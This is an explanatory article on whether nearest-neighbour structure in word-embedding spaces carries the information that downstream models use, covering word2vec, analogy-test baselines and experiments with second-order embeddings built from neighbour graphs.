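# Do nearest neighbours in an embedding space carry the information that downstream models use?

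## Word vectors, their neighbours and the claim at issue

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or some other input to a computer model. The embeddings a model assigns to all its inputs form an embedding space, where each input is a point and each number in its list is a coordinate along one dimension. Neural networks compute with numbers, so a program that classifies or translates text first replaces each word with its embedding. A downstream model is one that takes embeddings as input and learns a task from them.

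The coordinates of a modern embedding seldom mean anything on their own, so people who want to know what a vector stands for usually look at the words nearest to it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list the seven words closest to *frog* in one widely used set of vectors; the first three are *frogs*, *toad* and *litoria*, a genus of tree frogs. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features*, were prompted by Tal Linzen's 2016 study of word analogies to propose that downstream models also depend mostly on which words lie near which, and less on each word's exact position.

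### Coordinates with a meaning

Coordinates can have meanings if someone builds them in. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words by ratings of pleasantness, emotional intensity and control. On such scales *heartbreak* is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), which gives its ratings for pleasantness, intensity and control in that order.

Linguists of the same decade, among them Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, developed the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to apply it is to build a table with a row for every word and a column for every possible context word, where each cell records how often the two occur within a few words of each other. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *cherry* occurs near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *information* occurs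 near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 3,325 times. These coordinates are readable too, though there are tens of thousands of them and most are zero.

The usual measure of nearness between two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

The inner product v·w is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Dividing by the lengths keeps frequent words, whose counts are large, from seeming similar to everything. With only the columns *pie*, *data* and *computer*, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

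### How word2vec places a word

According to *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), many language systems of the time treated words as atomic units, represented by vocabulary indices that did not encode similarity. The paper introduced word2vec, a family of methods for learning short, dense word vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 coordinates. Its best-known variant, skip-gram with negative sampling, comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013).

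Skip-gram with negative sampling keeps two vectors for every word, one for its role as a target and one for its role as context for other words. Training starts from random numbers and moves a window through a large body of text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the window holds "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with *apricot* as the target and *jam* as one of its true context words. For each true pair the program also draws a few noise words at random, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. It then takes the inner product of the target vector w and a context vector c, passes it through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and treats the result as the probability that c really occurs near w. For one true context word c and noise words n₁ to nₘ, training lowers the loss

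L = −[log σ(c·w) + Σ log σ(−nᵢ·w)]

and to do so it changes the target vector by

w ← w + η[1 − σ(c·w)]c − η Σ σ(nᵢ·w)nᵢ

where η is a small step size. The vector for *apricot* thus moves towards the context vector of *jam* and away from those of *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. The context vectors move by the same kind of rule. At the end, most users keep the target vectors and throw the context vectors away.

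No term in this loss compares *apricot* with *peach*. If the two end up close together, it is because context words such as *jam*, *ripe* and *orchard* have pulled both the same way. This explanation is intuitive but loose. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) wrote that "we don't really know" why the method produces good word representations. They called the shared-context explanation "very hand-wavy" and asked for something more formal.

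A formal answer for one idealised kind of text comes from Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*. He assumes that every document is a mixture of a limited number of topics, and that each topic makes some words more probable than others. A word's topic loadings are its probabilities under the various topics. Let b stand for a word's loadings divided by its overall frequency, and Σ for the covariance of the topic mixtures across documents. For vectors that exactly reproduce how much more often than chance each pair of words co-occurs, the squared distance between words u and v is

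(b_u − b_v)ᵀ Σ (b_u − b_v)

so words with similar loadings receive similar vectors, and words with proportional loadings receive identical ones. Word2vec aims at the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios, and for that target Freyaldenhoven proves the same relation up to a bounded distortion, provided that every pair of words co-occurs at least sometimes. The proof concerns the target, which a trained embedding of limited size can only approximate. Even in the ideal case the theorem fixes distances between words and leaves the coordinates open up to a rotation or reflection.

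### Why single coordinates are arbitrary

That freedom comes from the update rule. Each step adds multiples of some vectors to others, and the multipliers depend only on inner products, which do not change when the whole space is rotated. Suppose that two runs process the same examples in the same order, but the second starts from a rotated copy of the first run's random vectors. Then each step of the second run is a rotated copy of the matching step of the first, and so is the finished space. The random starting vectors, not the text, therefore determine the orientation of the space.

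Multiplying all the target vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A, doesn't change any inner product between a target and a context vector, so it doesn't change the loss. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, use this to prove that the data do not determine skip-gram vectors uniquely. A penalty on long vectors rules out many of these transformations, but still allows rotations and reflections. Reversing the sign of every vector in a solution therefore gives another that fits equally well, so the average over all solutions, weighted by how well they fit, is zero for every word.

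This problem also affects neighbours to some extent. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) pointed out that, of all the invertible matrices, only rotations, reflections and uniform scalings, alone or combined, preserve cosines. They counted d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the loss, or 45,149 for vectors of 300 coordinates. Strictly speaking, then, the plain word2vec objective determines neither the coordinates nor the neighbours.

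In practice, the training procedure seems to determine most of what the objective leaves open. Zhou, Zheng and Huang (2020), in *RPD*, trained 300-coordinate vectors several times on the same Wikipedia text and compared the runs by the inner products among their word vectors. On their scale, identical spaces score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.95. Skip-gram runs from different random starts differed by 0.027 on average, and runs of GloVe, another popular method, by 0.059. According to *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (2018), the original word2vec program fixes its random seeds, but splitting the work among several processor threads still introduces considerable instability.

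### Four levels of description

An example with three invented words, each with two coordinates, shows what a rotation leaves unchanged. Let p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0.3) and r = (0.2, 1). The cosine of p and q is 1.3/(1.414 × 1.044), about 0.88. For p and r it is 1.2/(1.414 × 1.020), about 0.83, and for q and r it is about 0.47. So q is the nearest neighbour of p.

Now turn the plane by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The words move to p = (−1, 1), q = (−0.3, 1) and r = (−1, 0.2). Five of the six coordinates have changed. The second coordinate of p has kept its value only because p had two equal coordinates to begin with, and a turn of 30 degrees would have changed all six. The inner product of p and q is now 0.3 + 1, which is 1.3 as before. The other inner products and the lengths are likewise the same, so no cosine has moved and q is still the nearest neighbour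 of p. (Stretching one axis, by contrast, can give that place to r.)

One can therefore describe an embedding space in more or less detail. The coordinates are the fullest description. The next fullest is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors, which Zhou and colleagues used for their comparison. A ranking of distances keeps only the order of the pairs from closest to farthest. A neighbour list keeps only the k items closest to a given item, usually without their distances.

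| Level | The three words at this level | What it drops from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0.3), r = (0.2, 1) | – |
| Gram matrix | p·p = 2, q·q = 1.09, r·r = 1.04, p·q = 1.3, p·r = 1.2, q·r = 0.5 | The orientation of the axes |
| Ranking of distances | p–q, then p–r, then q–r | How long the vectors are and how far apart |
| Neighbour lists (k = 1) | p: q; q: p; r: p | The order of everything beyond the k-th neighbour |

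Going from coordinates to the Gram matrix loses very little, because the points can be rebuilt exactly from the matrix, except for a rotation or reflection. The later steps lose more, though the three-point example can't show the loss at the last step because its neighbour lists happen to imply the whole ranking. The Wikipedia text that Zhou and colleagues used has 25,097 distinct words. If each word's list contains ten neighbours, that list shows only that the other 25,086 words are farther away than those ten.

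Linking every item to the items on its list gives the neighbour graph. The links have a direction. In the example, r points to p, but p points to q, and a word may appear on no other word's list. An unweighted graph of ten nearest neighbours also gives every word ten links, regardless of how similar those neighbours are. In the news text that Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier used, the entry *1976_ferrari* has *1975_ferrari* and *1977_ferrari* among its ten nearest neighbours, at very high similarity. The rare name *cibber* has *snapping* and *overnight* among its ten, at very low similarity.

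Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*, used a similar descending order: position relative to the origin, distribution of the coordinate values, distances between all pairs, and distances between nearby pairs. It makes sense to list the origin separately, because moving every point by the same amount preserves the straight-line distances but changes the angles, and therefore the cosines and the Gram matrix.

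A list of nearest neighbours describes an embedding space more coarsely than the vectors do, but it is not always more stable. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier trained skip-gram three times on part of the same news collection and listed the ten nearest neighbours of *zucchini* each time. Seven words appeared on all three lists, including *garlic*, *sorbet* and *eggplant*, which came first every time. *Thyme* and *pancetta* made two lists each, and five other words made only one. Because a list stops at the k-th neighbour, a small shift in the vectors can swap words just inside the cutoff with words just outside it. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines the stability of a word as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two spaces share. For *zucchini*, this is 70 or 80 per cent, depending on which two runs one compares. The average of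 this share over items is called the neighbour overlap of the two spaces, or mutual k-NN.

### The 2017 hypothesis and three ways to read it

Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier granted that absolute position is "clearly informative", but hypothesised that "the relative position of words encodes the most critical information for downstream tasks". Part of their argument was that random initialisation makes single coordinates hard to interpret, and that reported correlations between single coordinates and meanings vary from study to study.

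"Relative position" could refer to the Gram matrix, the ranking or the neighbour lists, and the strength of the claim depends heavily on which is meant. The claim is close to trivial for the Gram matrix, because the matrix omits only the orientation, and a downstream model whose first layer multiplies its input by a learned matrix can make up for any rotation. The claim is much stronger if it refers to lists of ten words, and the 2017 paper goes on to make this stronger claim. It reports experiments with vectors rebuilt from a neighbour graph and concludes that the neighbourhoods hold "the lion's share" of the important information for its tasks, whatever the values of individual coordinates.

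The words "for downstream tasks" make this a hypothesis about extrinsic performance. Extrinsic evaluation trains a downstream model on the vectors and measures how well that model does its task. Intrinsic evaluation examines the vectors directly. WordSim-353, for instance, has human similarity ratings from 0 to 10 for 353 pairs of nouns (*plane* and *car* average 5.77), and an embedding scores well if its cosines correlate with the ratings. Such a test measures relative position, so a good score cannot show that relative position is what matters for downstream tasks.

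The claim that neighbours carry the information is also ambiguous. The weakest reading is that the information is *present*, meaning that someone can recover it from the neighbour relations alone. A researcher can test this by training a simple classifier to predict, for example, whether a word names a place, given only the word's neighbours. Success would show that the neighbour lists contain this information, but not that any other model uses it.

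A stronger reading is that neighbour relations are *sufficient* for a task. To test this, the researcher discards the original vectors, builds new ones from the neighbour lists alone and trains the downstream model afresh on them. The researcher then compares its score with the scores from the original vectors and from random vectors. The random baseline matters because a downstream model can learn a good deal from its own training examples even when its input vectors are meaningless. Sufficiency is always relative to a purpose. In Freyaldenhoven's topic model, for example, the expected average of a document's word vectors is sufficient for the document's mixture of topics, and hence for any question that depends on the text only through that mixture, but it doesn't help with questions about word order.

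The strongest reading is that a downstream model trained on the full vectors used the neighbour relations. Replacing the vectors with neighbour lists cannot establish this. For example, a model trained to separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones may use a direction in the full vector space, a line that combines many coordinates and has pleasant words at one end, without using neighbours at all. A second model given only neighbour lists may score just as well, because pleasant words tend to have pleasant neighbours. Equal scores would show that neighbour lists are sufficient for the task, but not how the first model works. To find that out, a researcher has to keep the trained model fixed, change its input and see which changes alter the output. One test is to shift the vectors along the direction while disturbing the neighbour lists as little as possible, and another is to scramble the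 neighbours while preserving the direction.

Published papers often switch between readings of the claim. Whitaker and colleagues write that extrinsic tasks "rely primarily on local similarity", which is a claim about what downstream models use. But their experiments trained downstream models on altered vectors, which tests whether local similarity is sufficient for those tasks.

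## Analogy tests and how much of the score comes from nearest neighbours

The 2017 hypothesis grew out of a result about word analogies, an intrinsic test of embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues proposed that word vectors encode relations as offsets, so that the offset from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the offset from *king* to *queen*. Adding one pair's offset to a third word's vector should then give a vector close to that word's partner. Analogy questions soon became a standard way to compare embeddings. Linzen (2016) examined how much of the score remains when the offset is left out, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*.

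### The offset method

An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?". In Linzen's example a is *debug*, a* is *debugging* and b is *scream*, so the right answer, b*, is *screaming*. The offset method works as follows:

1. Subtract a from a*. The difference, a* − a, is the offset.
2. Add the offset to b, which gives the point x = a* − a + b.
3. Compute the cosine between x and every word in the vocabulary, since x almost never coincides with a word.
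4. Strike out the three input words a, a* and b, and return the word with the highest remaining cosine.

The answer counts as right only if it is b*. Because the vocabulary is so large, guessing scores close to zero.

Success is supposed to mean that the offsets a* − a and b* − b are alike. But the third step lets in something else. If all vectors have length 1, ranking the candidates w by their cosine with x gives the same order as ranking them by

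cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, b)

The last term measures how close a candidate is to b. If a and a* are very similar, the first two terms nearly cancel for every candidate, so the ranking is little more than a list of b's nearest neighbours. If b* is first on that list, the method will return it even if the offset points in the wrong direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose *scream* is at (1, 0), *screaming* at (0.9, 0.4) and an unrelated word at (0.3, −0.95). The offset from *scream* to *screaming* is (−0.1, 0.4). If the other pair's offset is (0, −0.2), the cosine between the two offsets is −0.97, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Adding the other pair's offset to *scream* gives x = (1, −0.2), whose cosine is 0.98 with *scream*, 0.82 with *screaming* and 0.48 with the unrelated word. With *scream* excluded, *screaming* is the nearest word to x,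 and the test counts the answer as correct.

### Linzen's baselines

Linzen compared the usual procedure, which he called ADD, with variants that drop, weaken or reverse the offset.

| Function | Returns the word nearest to | Strikes out the input words |
|---|---|---|
| VANILLA | a* − a + b | No |
| ADD | a* − a + b | Yes |
| ONLY-B | b | Yes |
| IGNORE-A | a* + b | Yes |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | Yes |
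| REVERSE | a − a* + b*, where the right answer is b | Yes |

He ran them on the 19,544 questions that Mikolov's group published, which fall into 14 categories. Five concern world knowledge: common capitals, all capitals, US cities and their states, currencies, and nationalities. One pairs male with female words, and the other eight are grammatical, among them plurals, verb forms and comparatives. The vectors came from three skip-gram spaces trained on the same text, a large web corpus plus Wikipedia. The spaces differed only in whether the context was two, five or ten words on each side of the target.

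These results are for the five-word window. VANILLA, which allows the input words as answers, failed almost completely because the nearest word to x was b itself in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. ADD scored between 0.13 and 0.90 depending on the category. It beat the baselines in every category, but by very different margins. On plurals, ONLY-B reached 0.70 without using the example pair, and ADD-OPPOSITE, which moves away from the supposed answer, still reached 0.45.

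The 1,332 plural questions come from pairing 37 nouns with one another, and ONLY-B gives practically the same answer to all 36 questions about a given noun. Its plural score therefore depends on only about 37 distinct answers, and a score of 0.70 means that about 26 of the 37 singular nouns have their own plural as nearest neighbour.

As a second check, Linzen reversed the questions. Going from *debugging* back to *debug* uses the same offset with its sign changed, so a test that measured only offset consistency should give the same score in both directions. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For US cities it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, although a state has many cities and so no single correct match. Common capitals don't have this problem, and their accuracy still fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

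Across categories, the changes in ADD and ONLY-B under reversal correlated at 0.72, so where reversal made b* harder to find among b's neighbours, it tended to make the offset method worse too. With 14 categories this estimate is loose (a conventional 95 per cent interval is about 0.3 to 0.9), but a baseline that does not use the offset should not predict the offset method's behaviour at all.

### What the baselines add up to

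Linzen reported overall scores for ADD and its margins over two baselines. Subtracting the margins gives the baselines' own scores.

| Context window | ADD | ONLY-B | IGNORE-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Five words | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ten words | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the middle row, the share of questions that ADD solves and ONLY-B misses could in principle be anywhere from 0.36 to the full 0.60, because the two methods need not solve the same questions. Each question that ONLY-B solves and ADD misses raises that share above 0.36. Subtracting ONLY-B's 0.24 from ADD's 0.60 therefore doesn't show how much of the score comes from neighbours and how much from offsets.

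When the offset method (ADD) and the nearest-neighbour baseline both answer a question correctly, the success can't be credited to nearness alone. If every plural lies the same short step from its singular, the plural will be both the nearest neighbour and the word at the end of the offset. Nearness may also explain most of ADD's success on a question that the baseline gets wrong. If the correct answer, b*, is the second-nearest neighbour of b, even a crude offset will work as long as it moves b* ahead of the nearest one.

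So the table supports only the claim that, in these spaces, nearness to b is enough to answer between a tenth and a quarter of the questions, and that the offset method answers at least twice as many.

### How later papers cited the result

Linzen criticised the test itself, objecting in his abstract that the offset method "conflates offset consistency with largely irrelevant neighborhood structure". The test is meant to measure whether a relation corresponds to a consistent offset, and the neighbourhoods are irrelevant to that. He asked other researchers to report ONLY-B, and if possible IGNORE-A, next to their analogy scores, and he treated a wide margin over these baselines as better evidence than a high score. By that standard, the two-word window gave the strongest evidence for consistent offsets, although its score was the lowest of the three.

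Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier cited him for a different claim. Their introduction credits his study with showing that neighbourhoods are "what matters most" for certain semantic tasks. Their review of earlier work is closer to his study, describing successes that "relied more on nearest neighborhood structure than consistent affine transformations". In the same year, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, cited him for the point that cosine similarity often just reflects nearest-neighbour structure. A later survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), keeps to what he measured, which is that the offset method does worse when the words are less similar and often returns an input word unless input words are excluded.

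The results partly support the 2017 reading, but "matters most" overstates them. VANILLA almost always returned b, and on plurals the nearest neighbours accounted for most of the score. However, ONLY-B earned less than half of ADD's overall score in every space, and its best category was morphological, not semantic.

The larger difficulty is that the test ends with a nearest-neighbour search, so its score has to depend on neighbours, whatever else the vectors contain. A downstream model makes no such search and can use any direction in the space. Linzen's ONLY-B result shows that, for most of the nouns tested, the noun's nearest neighbour is its plural. But he trained no downstream model, so his experiments don't show whether neighbour lists are sufficient for a downstream task. He remarked only that world knowledge and formal properties of words are likely to help with different downstream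 tasks.

### Proximity and consistency measured apart

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, studied the same issue with harder questions from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 98,000 questions about 40 relations in four groups: inflections (*student*, *students*), derivations (*bake*, *baker*), encyclopedic facts (*Athens*, *Greece*) and lexicographic relations such as synonyms and opposites.

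Rogers and colleagues sorted the questions by the cosine between b and its true partner b*. With GloVe vectors, the offset method answered 1.3 per cent of the questions correctly where that cosine was below 0.1, 17.3 per cent where it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85.5 per cent where it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Accuracy followed a similar pattern with word2vec vectors. When they allowed the input words as answers, GloVe's overall accuracy fell from 26.1 to 6.0 per cent, but the right word was among the top three in 34 per cent of cases, so it often ranked just behind the input words.

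A curve like this can't by itself separate the effect of nearness from the effect of regular offsets, because inflected forms of a word lie close together and may also have more regular offsets than synonyms do. The offset theory even predicts some closeness. If *Paris* differs from *France* mainly in being a capital, the two should otherwise be similar.

Rogers and colleagues asked for the *re-* form of *marry* ten times, each time with a different example pair for the prefix. The neighbours of *marry* were the same throughout, so any change in the answer had to come from the offset. The pair *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. The other nine pairs led to *marries*, *marrying*, *fiancée*, *betrothed* or *eloped*. The offset did change the answer, but here the answers were all from a small set of words near *marry*, and only one pair gave the right one.

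They also tested a supervised method, LRCos, which learns from examples to recognise the target class (words for women, say) and then looks for the member of that class closest to b. It answered 44.3 per cent of the questions, against 26.1 per cent for the offset method, and did better on near targets too. The offset method can therefore fail even when the vectors contain the relation.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, took the score apart algebraically. Write o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the cosine between b + o_a and the right answer is proportional to

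b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b

The first term measures how similar b and b* are, and the second measures how similar the two offsets are. The third is the same for every candidate answer. In Google's word2vec vectors, the first term was large, and the second was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the first.

The same algebra explains why VANILLA returns b. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b only if

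o_a·o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition is therefore that the cosine between them exceeds 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. For inflections, the best of the four BATS groups, the average cosine between offsets was 0.295.

Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are typically about as long as the word vectors themselves. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. The finding corrects Rogers and colleagues' suggestion that b is nearest because the offset is typically short, as in the two-coordinate example above. The offsets are long enough, but their directions don't agree well enough to make another word nearer than b.

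Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures for judging whether a relation's offsets agree enough to count as a regularity. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, this average can be high even for wrong pairs such as *France* and *Ottawa*, because their offsets will be roughly parallel. Pairing consistency accounts for this by shuffling the partners within a relation and testing how well offset similarity separates the true pairs from the shuffled ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

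| Relations (word2vec) | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflections, the true offsets are much more parallel than the shuffled ones, so the regularity is real. For facts such as capitals, the offsets remain mostly parallel even after shuffling. A correct answer there probably depends both on an offset that leads towards capitals in general and on the right capital being close to its country.

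The standard analogy test can also rank embeddings wrongly. Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on a database of general knowledge, scored 0.360 on inflections, against 0.686 for word2vec, yet its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924 against 0.851. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the test should be abandoned but that the regularities it was meant to detect exist.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of where such regularities come from. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. The probability that two words co-occur is then a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of that probability is a sum, and vectors fitted to it change by a fixed amount whenever a given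 attribute changes. *King* and *queen* differ only in the feminine attribute, as do *man* and *woman*, so the two offsets are identical.

The model also explains why analogies survive the deletion of every direct co-occurrence of the paired words from the data. With eight attributes and 256 possible words, the deletion changes only 256 of the 65,536 entries in the co-occurrence table, and the main directions of the space barely move. Korchinski and colleagues made the same deletion in counts from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell very little. Their Wikipedia score is open to Linzen's objection because it again records how often the nearest word is the right one, but the mathematical result is not, because it concerns the offsets themselves. That result assumes independent attributes, which is only roughly true of real vocabularies, and words with several meanings, like *bank*, don't fit the model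 well.

### Analogies in language models

Few of the newer studies report anything like ONLY-B. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It reports BATS results for static vectors, commercial embedding models and the hidden states (internal vectors) of large language models, and includes a baseline named SimilarToB. The appendix describes this baseline as a search around the second word of the example pair, but the scores make sense only as a search around b, which is ONLY-B.

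| Embedding | Inflections: offset | Inflections: baseline | Facts: offset | Facts: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.775 | 0.394 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| GloVe | 0.720 | 0.324 | 0.262 | 0.132 |
| OpenAI ADA-002 | 0.761 | 0.276 | 0.115 | 0.038 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.230 | 0.130 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

ADA-002, a model built to produce embeddings, matches word2vec on inflections while relying less on nearest neighbours. By Linzen's standard, that is stronger evidence for offsets. In LLaMA3, using the offset gives slightly worse results than leaving it out, and Mahajan and colleagues found the same for Mistral and OLMo. These models are trained to predict the next token, and the vectors came from their last layer, with a single word as input and no context. Vectors taken this way may be a poor source of information about a word's meaning.

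Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. They had earlier identified attention heads in this model (components that move information between positions in a text) that copy a word's meaning and not its spelling. When they combined the weights of 80 such heads into one matrix and multiplied the hidden states by it, nearest-neighbour accuracy on these analogies rose from 47 to 80 per cent.

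Unlike ADD, their test used only the words of the task in question as candidates, which makes it easier. It also seems to have kept the input words as candidates, since wrong answers were often one of them, and this makes it much harder. When b is a candidate, staying near b returns b itself, which counts as an error, so the score can't come from nearness to b alone. It may still come partly from the mixture that Fournier and colleagues described, in which the offset leads to capitals in general and nearness selects *Beijing*.

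In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied the answers that people and six language models give to analogy questions, rather than accuracy. For 846 questions, they ranked about 2.2 million GloVe words twice, by the offset method and by similarity to the third word alone. On average, the similarity ranking placed the given answers higher, by about 27,000 places for people's answers and 13,000 for the models'.

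That average depends heavily on a few bad misses, with one per cent of the human answers contributing half of the offset method's mean rank. The offset method was ahead near the top of the list, up to rank 33 for people and rank 80 for the models. It also predicted quality better. When volunteers rated how well the completed analogies held, the models' answers beat the human ones by more where they fitted the offset better, and by slightly less where they were more similar to the third word. Neighbours are therefore a good guide to the full range of answers that people and models give, but offsets better indicate which of those answers are good.

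However, Liu and colleagues found little evidence that the language models use their own offsets to reach their answers. Agreement between offsets in GloVe predicted the volunteers' ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 for the same measure taken inside four open models.

Research on how transformers solve analogies suggests that the embedding vectors are only part of the mechanism. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial analogies and found two components. Relations line up geometrically in the embedding space, and later parts of the network apply a mapping from an item in one domain to its counterpart in another. They saw the same trends in pretrained language models. According to *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), language models often have as much trouble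 applying a relation as encoding it. A model can therefore have well-aligned offsets in its embeddings and still fail at the analogy.

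## Experiments that give a model only the neighbour relations

Linzen's study left open whether neighbour lists are enough for a downstream model. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier tested this directly in 2017 by training downstream models on vectors rebuilt from such lists alone. In 2019 Whitaker and colleagues, including both of them, tested it on more tasks and compared neighbour lists with other reduced descriptions. The 2017 and 2019 studies both used static word vectors, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs.

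Downstream models usually take a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word, so an experimenter has to convert the neighbour lists back into vectors. The model's score therefore depends both on what the lists contain and on how well this conversion works.

### From vectors to a graph and back

Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier worked in four steps:

1. They trained skip-gram vectors of 100 coordinates on Gigaword, a large archive of newswire text, with a context window of eight words. They left out words that occur fewer than four times.
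2. They linked every word to the ten words whose vectors had the highest cosine with its own. All links counted the same.
3. They passed this graph, and nothing else, to a program called node2vec, which gave every word a new vector of 100 coordinates.
4. They trained downstream models on the new vectors and compared the scores with those from the original vectors.

They called the new vectors second-order embeddings.

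Aditya Grover and Jure Leskovec published node2vec in 2016 as a general method for turning the nodes of a network into vectors. When the nodes are words, the program starts at one word and follows randomly chosen links from word to word for a fixed number of steps. The words it visits form a "sentence". After many such walks from every word, it runs skip-gram on the sentences, as word2vec does on real text. Words that often appear near the same other words on these walks receive similar vectors.

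Step 3 discards the original coordinates, the cosines, the order of the ten neighbours, and the difference between a tight neighbourhood, like that of *1976_ferrari*, and a loose one, like that of *cibber*. To measure the loss of that difference, Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier took the ten words with the loosest neighbourhoods in each space. The lowest cosine between one of these words and one of its neighbours was 0.24 in the original space and 0.75 in the second-order space. Among the ten tightest neighbourhoods, the second-order cosines clustered around 0.999.

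If a downstream model does well with second-order embeddings, the graph must contain the information the model uses, because these embeddings get all their information about the words from the graph.

### Scores on three tasks

The first task was named entity recognition, which means labelling the names in news articles as persons, locations, organisations or "miscellaneous". The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the true names that it finds). Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier used the tagger from *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016). Its core is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory of what it has read. This one reads each sentence both forwards and backwards.

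The second task used the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The third task used a Microsoft collection of 5,801 sentence pairs, and the model had to decide whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases.

| Input vectors | Entities (F1) | SNLI (test accuracy) | Paraphrases (F1) |
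|---|---|---|---|
| Original skip-gram | 87.56 | 82.34 | 79.8 |
| Second-order | 86.66 | 81.15 | 79.4 |
| Second-order, from three skip-gram runs | 86.48 | 81.43 | 79.3 |
| Original and second-order side by side | 87.46 | 81.87 | 78.9 |

On each task, the second-order vectors scored within 1.2 points of the original ones. The conclusion that neighbourhoods hold "the lion's share" of the important information is based on these small gaps.

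The third row comes from a variant meant to reduce the effect of random starting vectors. Its graph combines three skip-gram runs, and the weight of a link is the share of runs in which the second word is on the first word's neighbour list, so a neighbour that appears in only one run has weight 1/3. The change made little difference to the scores.

In the fourth row, each word has 200 coordinates, 100 from each kind of vector. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier concluded from results with such combined vectors that second-order embeddings contain different information from the originals. This can't be strictly true for a single skip-gram run, because the program computes the second-order vectors from the original ones. Apart from random noise, they contain nothing that the originals lack, though some of it may still be easier for a particular model to use in that form. The three-run version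 does add information, from the lists of two other runs. Combining this version with the original vectors raised SNLI accuracy from 82.34 to 82.70 per cent, or 36 more correct answers among 10,000.

### The missing random vectors

None of the study's tables includes a random-vector baseline, so a small performance gap between original and second-order vectors may mean either that the neighbour graph preserves the useful information or that the task hardly needs word vectors.

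How much the choice of starting vectors matters can depend on the task. *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (2016) compares different starting vectors in one network. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, accuracy was 97.13 per cent with random vectors and 97.55 per cent with GloVe vectors, so almost any vectors would pass a sufficiency test on that task. For named entity recognition, F1 was 80.76 with random vectors and 91.21 with GloVe vectors.

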